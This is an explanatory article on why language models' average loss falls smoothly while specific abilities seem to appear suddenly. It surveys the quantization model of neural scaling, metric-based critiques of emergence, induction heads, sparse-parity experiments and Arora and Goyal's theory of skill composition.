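# Why smooth loss can hide sudden skills: the quantization model and theories of skill composition

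## The puzzle: smooth average loss and sudden abilities

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. As developers build larger models and train them on more text, the average error of these predictions falls along a smooth and predictable curve. But performance on particular tasks has often improved suddenly. For example, a small model fails at three-digit addition, a model ten times larger fails too, and then a still larger one succeeds. Two theories from 2023 are attempts to explain how both patterns can occur together. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns many separate skills one at a time, and that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal's theory of complex skills deals with tasks that need several skills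 at once.

### Loss and scaling laws

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. The penalty is 0 if p is 1, about 0.69 if p is 0.5, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. The average penalty over a large body of text is called the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and lower is better. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

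Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on scale. They trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets.) The training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When the model's size was the only bottleneck, loss followed the number of parameters N closely:

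L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

This is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Multiplying N by a given factor multiplies the loss by the same amount anywhere on the curve. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Halving the loss would take a model roughly nine thousand times larger. The relation is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and Kaplan and colleagues found similar lines for the number of training tokens (exponent 0.095) and total training computation (0.050).

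The 2020 formula would eventually carry the loss to zero, which cannot happen, as its authors noted. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect predictor could not know which name a stranger is about to give. A more recent statement of the law, in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α

Here C is parameters, data or computation, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large C becomes. Scaling can remove only the excess loss, L − L∞, which falls roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes. The monograph treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. A theory that builds a model's performance from separate skills has to reproduce this shape, including its small exponent.

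### Abilities that appeared abruptly

A smooth loss curve doesn't show the size at which a model should start being able to add. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which abilities seemed to appear at a certain size. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above it.

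Arithmetic was one of the main examples. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

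A flat stretch in performance could be misleading, as it was on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

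These thresholds were measured on particular models from 2020 to 2022, and they depend on the model as well as the task. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and architectural differences might explain this. They also sorted 210 tasks by hand to see whether some types were especially prone to jumps, and found no clear trend. Arithmetic and mathematics provided some of the earliest examples but had a relatively low share of the jumps.

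A different kind of sharp transition happens while a single model trains. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a small circuit that copies repeated text using two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, called the induction head, uses those records to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the same continuation more likely. After a rare surname has appeared once, the circuit can complete it from its first fragment when it appears again.

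Induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. To measure how much the model gains from context, Olsson and colleagues tracked how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during that period and then stayed there. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the model became better, as expected, at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred before. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had until then been followed by "Dursley".

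The evidence that the circuit caused the change is strongest for small models. A one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit, and it showed no jump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, the jump appeared in one-layer models too, and it came earlier in deeper models. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. For the largest models, the evidence was correlational and came from as few as 15 snapshots of a training run.

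The two kinds of transition are easy to confuse. Each point on Wei and colleagues' graphs is a separate, finished model, plotted by size or total computation. Olsson and colleagues followed one model at a time and plotted its progress against training tokens. A jump on one axis need not appear on the other. Induction heads formed in the same training window in models of many sizes, so a comparison of finished models with two or more layers would show no jump. Conversely, a large model that can add where a smaller one cannot may have learned addition slowly during training.

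### How an average of steps can look smooth

Suppose a model can acquire 5,000 skills. Each matters for one token in 5,000, and acquiring it suddenly cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 1. Each acquisition then lowers the average loss by 2/5,000, or 0.0004 nats. If the acquisitions happen at different points, the average falls from 3 to 1 in 5,000 steps. On a graph 20 centimetres high, each step would measure 0.04 millimetres, less than the thickness of the line. A test of a single skill, however, would show a sudden improvement.

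Sudden improvements average into a smooth loss curve only if each one is small and they happen at different times. The improvement from induction heads is large because they help wherever text repeats itself. Their formation left a visible bump in the overall loss curve, the only one Olsson and colleagues saw. They remarked that the emergence of arithmetic, by contrast, would have a microscopic effect on a curve that averages over so many tokens.

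Later in 2022, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the induction-head study, suggested that smooth loss curves may be sums of many small phase changes, one for each circuit a network forms, and that scaling laws may reflect the statistics of those circuits. Nanda had trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers and had split its loss by the digits of the answer. The loss on each of the six digits dropped suddenly at a different time, which made the total loss curve bumpy. With thousands of components instead of six, the bumps would disappear. Nanda presented this extension to large models as speculation. Nanda also suggested why the drops are sudden. The two heads of an induction circuit are of little use without each other, so training at first strengthens each only weakly. Once both exist in rough form, improving one makes the other more useful, and progress speeds up.

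The arithmetic shows only that the two patterns are compatible. Five thousand skills that improved gradually would give an equally smooth average, so a smooth curve is not evidence of hidden steps. Steps alone also don't produce a power law. Equal steps spaced evenly along a logarithmic scale of model size would make the loss fall by a fixed amount with each doubling, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls by a fixed percentage. A power law therefore depends on the size and timing of the steps, which the quantization model explains by some skills being needed far more often than others.

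### Sharpness that comes from the metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives a rival explanation that needs no hidden steps. Suppose the loss per token on some task falls smoothly with scale, so the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of the answer is correct. If the answer has ten tokens and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

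| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7 has made real progress, but its exact-match score on a test of a few dozen questions may well stay at zero. The later rise from 0.9 to 0.99 looks like a breakthrough. The number of wrong tokens, shown in the last column, falls steadily throughout. Token errors are not strictly independent, since a missed carry in a sum can spoil several digits. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this, but assumed independence because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

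They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. Having few model sizes to compare also makes improvement look more sudden. They had access to only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest, at 175 billion parameters, is 26 times the size of the next, at 6.7 billion, so a lot of gradual improvement could go unseen between them.

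Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their cases from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. Multiple-choice grade awards a point only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared.

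Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved among small models while the main score stayed near chance. But they thought the metric didn't fully explain the jumps. Scores on three tasks with written answers jumped even under metrics that give partial credit, and so did scores on many multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right.

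Michaud has used multiple-choice tests to reply to the metric argument. Take a question with options A to D. A weak model might give each letter a probability of 1% and leave the rest to other words. Its loss is 4.6 nats, and its accuracy is 25% if it has to pick a letter. A better model has learned that one of the four letters must come next, so it gives each 25%. Its loss is only 1.4 nats, but its accuracy is still 25% because it has learned nothing about which letter is right. A model with the knowledge being tested might give the right letter 70%, for a loss of 0.36 nats. About three quarters of the fall in loss came before any of that knowledge was learned. So a smooth decline in loss before a jump in accuracy does not show that the tested ability was growing all along.

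Wei and colleagues' own data seem to show a variant of this. They looked at the probabilities of right and wrong options in three tasks, rescaled to add up to one across the options so that moving probability onto the answer letters could not lower the loss. Average loss still fell while accuracy stayed near chance. They attributed this to small models giving extreme probabilities. A model that puts 99% on one of two options at random has an average loss of 2.3 nats, against 0.69 for one that gives each 50%, yet both are right half the time. At a larger scale, accuracy rose as the probabilities of right and wrong options diverged.

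Multiple-choice scores can also understate what a model knows. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), drawing on earlier work, attributes the jumps on MMLU to models learning the answer format. If so, a model might know much of the material before it can answer with a letter, and the jump in its score would mark when it learned the format.

A harsh metric can make gradual progress look sudden, and a smooth metric can blend a sudden gain with mostly unrelated gradual ones. Both effects can occur in the same task. Changing the metric does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the model's general training loss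 had dropped below a certain level. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that failed and successful training runs formed separate clusters when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Part of the dispute is over definitions, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but climbs steadily on a finer one. The narrower, factual disagreement is over how the loss on a given task falls. Schaeffer and colleagues' model assumes that per-token loss on the task improves smoothly, whereas in the quantization model the loss itself drops abruptly where a prediction depends on a single skill.

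## Theory and artificial tasks: skills learned one at a time

The quantization model takes its name from Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. Michaud and colleagues made a similar assumption about what a network knows. A quantum (plural quanta) is a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill that a network either has or lacks. They offered three conjectures:

1. Prediction breaks down into quanta, and a network's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
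2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful first. A larger network gets further down the same list.
3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. The kth quantum on the list helps with a share p_k of all tokens, and p_k is proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is some positive number.

If a is 1, the tenth quantum helps a hundredth as often as the first. If a is close to 0, it helps about a tenth as often, and rare skills make up much more of the total.

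### From use frequencies to a scaling law

Two simplifications turn these conjectures into a loss curve. Each token depends on a single quantum, and learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, Δ, whichever quantum it is. Once a network has learned the first n quanta, the only tokens with avoidable loss are those that need a later one. The excess loss is therefore Δ times their share:

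L_n − L∞ = Δ (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The shares must add up to 1, so p_k = k^−(a+1) / Z, where Z is the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k. For large n, an integral is a good approximation to the remaining sum:

L_n − L∞ ≈ (Δ/Z) ∫ₙ^∞ x^−(a+1) dx = (Δ/aZ) n^−a

So the excess loss is a power law in the number of quanta learned, with exponent a. The assumption of equal gains is not essential. If a network that lacks a quantum predicts tokens from their overall frequency, rarer quanta bring larger gains. The formula then has an extra logarithmic factor, whose effect on the slope fades as n grows.

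Developers choose parameters, data and training time, not n, so we need a rule connecting each of these to n. For parameters, suppose every quantum takes up C parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for N/C quanta, and its excess loss is proportional to N^−a.

Suppose a network needs to see τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k that use quantum k. The last quantum learned, n, satisfies D·p_n = τ, so n is proportional to D^(1/(a+1)). Substituting this into n^−a gives an exponent of a/(a+1) for data. Training steps give the same exponent if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used.

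| Resource | Number of quanta learned | Exponent of excess loss | If a = 0.083 | If a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | proportional to N | a | 0.083 | 0.40 |
| Training examples, D | proportional to D^(1/(a+1)) | a/(a+1) | 0.077 | 0.29 |
| Training steps, S | proportional to S^(1/(a+1)) | a/(a+1) | 0.077 | 0.29 |

Each row describes the case where one resource is the only bottleneck. In practice, larger networks also learn more efficiently, so developers can trade parameters against data.

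The data exponent was not new. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had derived it for a learner that only memorizes. This learner stores labelled items in a table, for example words with their categories, and classifies an item correctly if it has met that item before. One example suffices, so τ is 1. If item i turns up with probability p_i, the chance of an error after D examples is

E(D) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^D

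Each term is the chance that the next item is i, multiplied by the chance that none of the first D items was i. An item much more common than one in D is almost certainly in the table, and a much rarer one is almost certainly missing. When the probabilities follow the power law above, the error falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

How fast the error falls depends on the item frequencies. Hutter found that it falls exponentially with a finite number of equally common items. With infinitely many items whose frequencies fall off exponentially, it falls as 1/D, far faster than a language model's loss. Power-law frequencies gave the small exponents. Hutter called the learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning and did not address scaling with model size. Michaud and colleagues added the parameter rule and a threshold of many examples. The threshold also makes a single training run less noisy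 than Hutter's.

### What the model forecasts

For one family of language models, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083. If a has that value, doubling the parameters doubles the number of quanta a network learns but cuts the excess loss by only about 6%, because the new quanta are all rarer than the old ones. Even after a network had learned a million quanta, about 30% of the original excess loss would remain.

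The model also gives a rule for when a particular skill should appear. Suppose a network has only just learned a skill that helps with one token in a million. Learning a skill that helps with one in ten million takes ten times the data, because the network has to see the same number of relevant examples. That skill is also 10^(1/1.083), or about 8.4, times further down the list, so it takes 8.4 times the parameters. The parameter figure isn't very sensitive to a, and would be 6.8 if a were 0.2. Scaling either data or parameters by these amounts lowers the excess loss smoothly by 16%, and the average loss doesn't show when the new skill appears.

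To use the rule, a forecaster would need the skill's use frequency, and nobody can yet measure these frequencies well. The use frequency of addition, for example, is the share of tokens on which being able to add lowers the loss. Counting the sums in a training set does not measure this, because a network might complete some of them from memory or by copying.

The loss curve is also a poor check on whether a network has learned everything it should have by a given size. In 2026 Michaud considered a model that never learns every Mth quantum on the list. The tokens that need those quanta keep their full loss, which raises the floor by Δ·M^−(a+1), but the loss above the new floor still falls with exponent a. With M = 10 and a = 0.083, the floor rises by about 8% of the original excess loss, and the model would have to learn over a trillion quanta before the remaining reducible loss shrank to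 that size. A network could therefore lack a tenth of all skills, including some common ones, and still have a scaling law that looks normal.

### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with the required structure to test whether a real network could behave this way. A parity problem is to determine whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd or even. In a sparse parity problem, only a few bits of a longer string affect the answer, and the network must learn from examples which ones.

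Their version, multitask sparse parity, contained 500 such problems. Each input began with 500 control bits, with only the bit for the current subtask turned on, followed by 100 random task bits. Each subtask had its own three task bits, fixed in advance, and the answer was their parity. Finding only one or two of the three doesn't help predict the answer, because the remaining bits flip it half the time, so each subtask is close to all-or-nothing.

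With a = 0.4, the frequency of subtask k was proportional to k^−1.4. A batch of 20,000 examples contained about 6,900 of the most common subtask and about one of the rarest. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps. Separate runs fixed the network's size and varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, and the mean loss fell smoothly as an approximate power law. The same pattern appeared when the size of the network or training set varied, with networks failing at a given subtask below a certain scale and succeeding above it. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because the initial weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

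The exponents fitted less well. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45. One reason is that a subtask ten times rarer needed only about 6.5 times as many steps, rather than the expected ten. Correcting for this alone would raise the prediction only to 0.35. The finite number of subtasks probably contributes too, since the derivation assumes infinitely many, while here the loss can reach zero once all 500 are learned.

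When they varied a, the parameter exponent was below a when a was small and above a when a was large. The data exponent was well above a/(a+1) when a was small. But the number of subtasks learned grew roughly as D^(1/(a+1)) when they kept training past the point of lowest average test loss. For the loss measurements, they had stopped at that point, before the network had learned some of the subtasks.

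They also used the dataset to test their method for finding quanta. The method groups examples by how similarly each would change the network's weights, then uses the group sizes to estimate how often each quantum is used. The true frequencies fell with an exponent of 1.4, but the group sizes gave an estimate of about 1.1. An error this large is a reason for caution about forecasts for real text, where the true frequencies are unknown.

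### Gradual progress behind a sudden drop

The loss can drop suddenly even when the network is changing gradually. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) had already studied single sparse parity problems in many kinds of network. The error typically stayed near 50% for most of training, then fell sharply. Two results count against blind search, in which the weights wander until they happen upon the right bits. Blind search should make some runs succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million runs. The time to success also depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

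Barak and colleagues argue that the training signal slightly favours the relevant bits from the beginning. Each update adds to that advantage, but the loss barely changes until the network uses all the relevant bits together. They observed the weights moving steadily away from their starting values during the plateau. For an idealized network and parities of three or more bits, they proved that the error is at least 49% for almost all of the time before the network succeeds.

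This is an objection to the first conjecture if "learned or not learned" is meant to describe what happens inside the network. The derivation of the scaling law still holds, because it requires only that the loss on each subtask switch from high to low. But indivisible modules learned all at once are a poor description of how networks learn parity, the task chosen to illustrate them. Even the plateau depends on the network, since the error began to fall immediately in wide networks with polynomial activation functions.

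Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out a version in which gradual learning produces the S-shaped curves. Their model comes with the correct function for every parity subtask built in, and has to learn only how strongly to use each one. That strength is the product of two weights, a simple stand-in for a network with two layers. The larger one weight is, the faster the other grows, much as the two heads of an induction circuit reinforce each other. If full strength is 1, the strength of skill k after T steps is

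R_k(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/R₀ − 1) e^(−2ηp_kT))

where R₀ is the starting strength and η is the learning rate. Starting from 0.001, a skill climbs from 10% to 90% of full strength in just under a doubling of training time. T appears only in a product with p_k, so a skill half as common follows the same curve at half the speed. Michaud and colleagues had to assume that learning time is inversely proportional to use frequency; here it follows from the equations of training.

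Nam and colleagues proved scaling laws for this model, using squared error as the loss, and obtained the same exponents, a for parameters and a/(a+1) for data and time. They also derived an exponent for computation, taken as N × T. The best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train just long enough to learn the Nth skill, which takes time proportional to N^(a+1). Computation is then proportional to N^(a+2), so the loss falls with exponent a/(a+2).

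They then tried to predict a real two-layer network's progress on five parity skills, the rarest about 13 times less common than the first. They fitted a single number for each resource, using a network trained on only one skill. This network learned 22 times more slowly than the solvable model, and needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons to learn the skill. With these numbers fixed, the formulas roughly predicted the points at which each of the five skills appeared.

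The real network took longer to perfect each skill because it assembles a parity function from several neurons that learn at different speeds. It also improved more abruptly with data than the formula predicted. Small networks sometimes learned a rarer skill in place of a more common one, which contradicts the strict order in the second conjecture. In a transformer trained on five skills, the skills appeared at times that followed the predicted power law.

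### When skills wait their turn

The mismatch in the step exponent seems to come partly from the optimizer, the rule that turns training errors into changes to the weights. Nam and colleagues used plain gradient descent for their timing test on the two-layer network, while Michaud and colleagues had used Adam, a common alternative that rescales the updates. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Liu, Liu, Michaud and colleagues trained a network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and rapid progress on it began only after the network had learned the more frequent one.

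A simplified optimizer that moves every weight by a fixed amount, using only the direction of the training signal, shows why a network can learn a frequent task first and then a rarer one. Before the network has learned either task, the frequent one determines the direction for nearly every weight. Once the network has mastered that task, its signal fades, and the rarer task sets the direction while the weights still move at full speed. Plain gradient descent makes smaller moves when the signal is weaker, so it learns the rare task slowly throughout.

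The Domino model takes this to its limit by assuming that the network learns skills strictly one after another, each in the same amount of time. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of training steps, so the step exponent is a rather than a/(a+1). For the parity experiment with a = 0.4, this raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to 0.40, closer to the measured 0.45. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different Adam settings, the best-performing settings mostly gave exponents between the two predictions.

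Skills are learned strictly one at a time only if each is much more common than the next. If a is 0.083, the hundredth skill is only about 1% more common than the hundred-and-first, so a network should learn many skills at once. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, learning was clearly one by one only for steep frequency distributions and the first few skills. The choice of model matters less when a is this small, since the two step exponents are then 0.083 and 0.077.

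### The same power law without jumps

The parity experiments show that ordinary training can produce a smooth power law out of many abrupt improvements. They can't show that language models improve this way, because the experimenters defined the separate subtasks, set their frequencies to follow a power law, and made partial answers nearly worthless. Text has no control bits to mark which skill a token needs, and some skills probably build on others. The structure of the data can also change the shape of the overall curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an S-shaped curve for one kind of data generated by a hidden hierarchy of rules.

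A matching exponent would not show that skills are learned suddenly, either. Suppose every skill improves gradually from the start, and the loss on its tokens shrinks in proportion to e^(−p_kT). The average excess loss is then proportional to Σ p_k e^(−p_kT). For rare skills this is almost exactly Hutter's sum, with steps in place of examples, so it gives the same exponent, a/(a+1), without a plateau or a jump in any skill. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler account of language modelling. To tell sudden learning from gradual learning, researchers need loss curves for individual predictions and repeated training runs to separate real jumps from noise.

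## Theory and artificial tasks: skills that combine

The quantization model starts from discrete skills and derives the scaling law. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) instead took the scaling law as an observed fact and derived from it how well a model must do on texts that call for several skills at once. They did not model training. In their theory, a model has a success rate on each skill, which they call competence, rather than simply having or lacking the skill.

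### The skill graph

Their main example is a sentence that Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, used in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group. To tell that it means the councilmen, a reader has to resolve the pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would need quite different knowledge.

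Arora and Goyal represent skills and texts as a graph, with skills on one side and texts, each a paragraph to a few pages long, on the other. Links join each text to the skills it requires. In the simplest version, each text requires exactly k skills, picked independently and at random from the full list. The theory doesn't require knowing what the skills are.

Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood a text. A human reader is certain who feared violence, so if a model is split evenly between the two groups, its entire loss of 0.69 nats on the answer is excess loss. Arora and Goyal connect the scaling law to comprehension by assuming that the average loss on such questions stays within a factor of about 1.1 of the excess loss on ordinary next-word prediction. They define competence on a skill as the success rate on questions about random texts that require that skill.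 A failure counts against every skill the text requires, even if only one was at fault.

### How far errors can concentrate

Suppose a model fails 10% of texts. The average error rate across skills is then also 10%, but the errors could be spread very unevenly. If each text needed only one skill, the model could fail half the texts for a fifth of the skills and none for the rest. Nobody knows in advance which texts a model will fail, so Arora and Goyal looked for a limit on this unevenness that holds for every possible set of failed texts.

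Random mixing limits how much errors can concentrate in one part of the skill list. A text that needs eight random skills draws an average of 1.6 of them from any given fifth of the list. If a tenth of the texts fail, the error rate on that fifth can reach 31% only if the failed texts draw an average of 4.9 of their eight skills from it. Only about 1% of all texts draw five or more, which is too few to raise the failed tenth's average that high.

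The general theorem uses t for the share of texts failed and q for the share of skills allowed to do badly. At least 1 − q of the skills have an error rate of at most b·t whenever

k · KL(bq‖q) > H(t)/t

where

H(t) = −t ln t − (1−t) ln(1−t)

KL(x‖q) = x ln(x/q) + (1−x) ln((1−x)/(1−q))

There are roughly e^(H(t)·N) ways to choose which tN of the N texts fail. The probability that a share bq of such a set's links lead to one particular group of skills is roughly e^(−ktN·KL), so a larger KL makes this less likely. If ktN·KL is larger than H(t)·N, the expected number of bad sets shrinks to zero as N grows. The number of ways to choose the skills doesn't matter, because the theory has far more possible texts than skills.

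With t = 0.1, H(t)/t is about 3.25. For q = 0.2, the theorem gives these limits:

| Skills per text, k | KL must exceed | Error rate of at least 80% of skills |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.63 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.81 | below about 40% |
| 8 | 0.41 | below about 31% |
| 16 | 0.20 | below about 24% |

For comparison, the 10% average alone guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of 50% or less. Mixing skills within texts strengthens this guarantee, and the improvement grows with the number of skills per text. Arora and Goyal therefore predicted that, at equal loss, complex text such as a college textbook should build skills more effectively than simple text. They knew of no study that had tested this.

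### From single skills to combinations

In the scaling law that Arora and Goyal used, increasing both parameters and training data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss. Their theory's best-known result is that the larger model then has the same guaranteed competence on pairs of skills that the smaller model had on single skills.

This follows from counting a text as failed if the total loss on its questions is at least 0.5. If the average loss per text is δ, at most a fraction 2δ of texts fail. Scaling up tenfold halves the average loss, so at most a fraction δ fail. If the texts are then joined at random, two at a time, and a joined text fails when either half does, at most a fraction 2δ of the joined texts fail, which is the same limit as for single texts before scaling. Each joined text needs 2k random skills, which form k random pairs. With these pairs in place of single skills, t and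 k are unchanged, so the theorem gives the same guarantee. A second tenfold increase extends the guarantee to combinations of four skills, provided that texts need at least four skills.

Arora and Goyal gave the example of a model that has become good at single skills, out of a set of 10,000, after training on 10 billion tokens. A thousandfold increase in data, with parameters to match, halves the excess loss about three times. The larger model should then be good at most of the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations of eight skills. Even if each of its 10 trillion training tokens were a separate text needing eight skills, the corpus would cover fewer than one combination in 100 trillion, so the model must handle combinations it has never seen.

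Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. If every text is a random mixture of skills, almost every new text is a new combination, so a model with low loss on new text must be handling new combinations. The theorem adds that the model's failures can't be concentrated on too many of the skills. The theory assumes the scaling law and doesn't explain how a network combines skills.

Real text is also far from a random mixture of skills. A recipe, for example, rarely requires knowledge of contract law. If the same combinations keep recurring, a model could have low loss on new text and still fail on unusual combinations, because they would make up a tiny share of that text. Arora and Goyal's theory allows for separate clusters of text, such as news and mathematics, but it cannot predict how quickly the loss falls in each. Its guarantees also apply only to text like the training data.

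The assumption about questions has only partial support. Arora and Goyal proved that if the excess loss at some position is ε, there is a question that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). The question is an artificial one about whether the next word is on one list or another. Because of the square root, halving ε lowers this bound by only 29%, while the argument about pairs requires the loss on questions to halve. The theory also doesn't specify how many questions a text has, so a measured loss can't be converted into a value of t.

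The limits improve steadily as the loss falls, so none of this produces a jump, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". A guarantee about most pairs also doesn't identify which pairs, so it can't be used to determine when a particular ability appears.

### Thresholds in networks of skills

Sharp transitions do appear if skills depend on one another during learning. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) keeps the graph of skills and texts but adds a rule that a text teaches a skill only if the learner already knows every other skill in the text. Learning one skill can therefore leave other texts with only one unknown skill, which the learner can then learn, causing a cascade.

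The cascade spreads only if there are enough training texts per skill. When texts need five skills on average, the threshold is about 2.5 texts per skill. According to Liao and colleagues' equations, a learner with two texts per skill ends up with about 11% of the skills and fails 99% of new texts. With three texts per skill, it learns nearly everything. The threshold falls to about 1.5 when texts need four skills on average, and to about 1 when they need three.

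Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, used the same cascade for basic concepts, then built a second graph that links two skills if they have occurred together often enough in training. Nayak and Varshney assume that if a model can combine A with B and B with C, it can also combine A with C. The model can then do any task whose skills are all connected by some path.

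In a random graph with few links, skills form small separate clusters. Once the average number of links per skill, d, passes 1, a giant connected component appears that contains a substantial share of all skills. A skill is outside this component only if none of its links lead into it, so the share γ of skills inside satisfies γ = 1 − e^(−dγ). A task that needs m random skills succeeds with probability at least γ^m.

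| Links per skill, d | Share in giant component, γ | Minimum accuracy, 2 skills | Minimum accuracy, 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

In Nayak and Varshney's calculations, d rises quickly enough with training computation to make accuracy look like a step. Advanced skills have their own graphs, which connect later because these skills need prerequisites and more shared occurrences. Accuracy on a task that mixes skills from many levels is an average over many such steps, so it improves smoothly. If the task's skills fall into a few separate groups of levels, accuracy rises, levels off and rises again, so a plateau doesn't necessarily mean that progress has ended. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) extends the graph to step-by-step reasoning, where a model must also find and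 carry out the right skills within a limited number of reasoning steps.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) provides some experimental support for such thresholds. It describes transformers trained on an artificial language, whose training data contained only a sparse selection of the valid pairings between entities and properties. Random graph theory predicts that the point at which the transformers generalize grows with the square root of the number of properties, and the measured transitions matched this prediction.

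The assumption that links carry over is more doubtful. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports tests on pairs of skills that language models perform well individually. Accuracy was 88% to 100% when each skill had its own call to the model, but 0.9% to 7.6% when one call had to combine them. The digit skills did combine with operations the models had seen in training, with a median accuracy of 100%, though this comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the type of operation.

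### When success is a product

Performance on a composite task can also jump simply because every part must be right. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set covered four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one attribute. The model learned to draw objects that differ from the large red circle in two attributes before it could draw the small blue triangle, which differs in all three. It gained that last ability suddenly, around the 40th pass through the training data.

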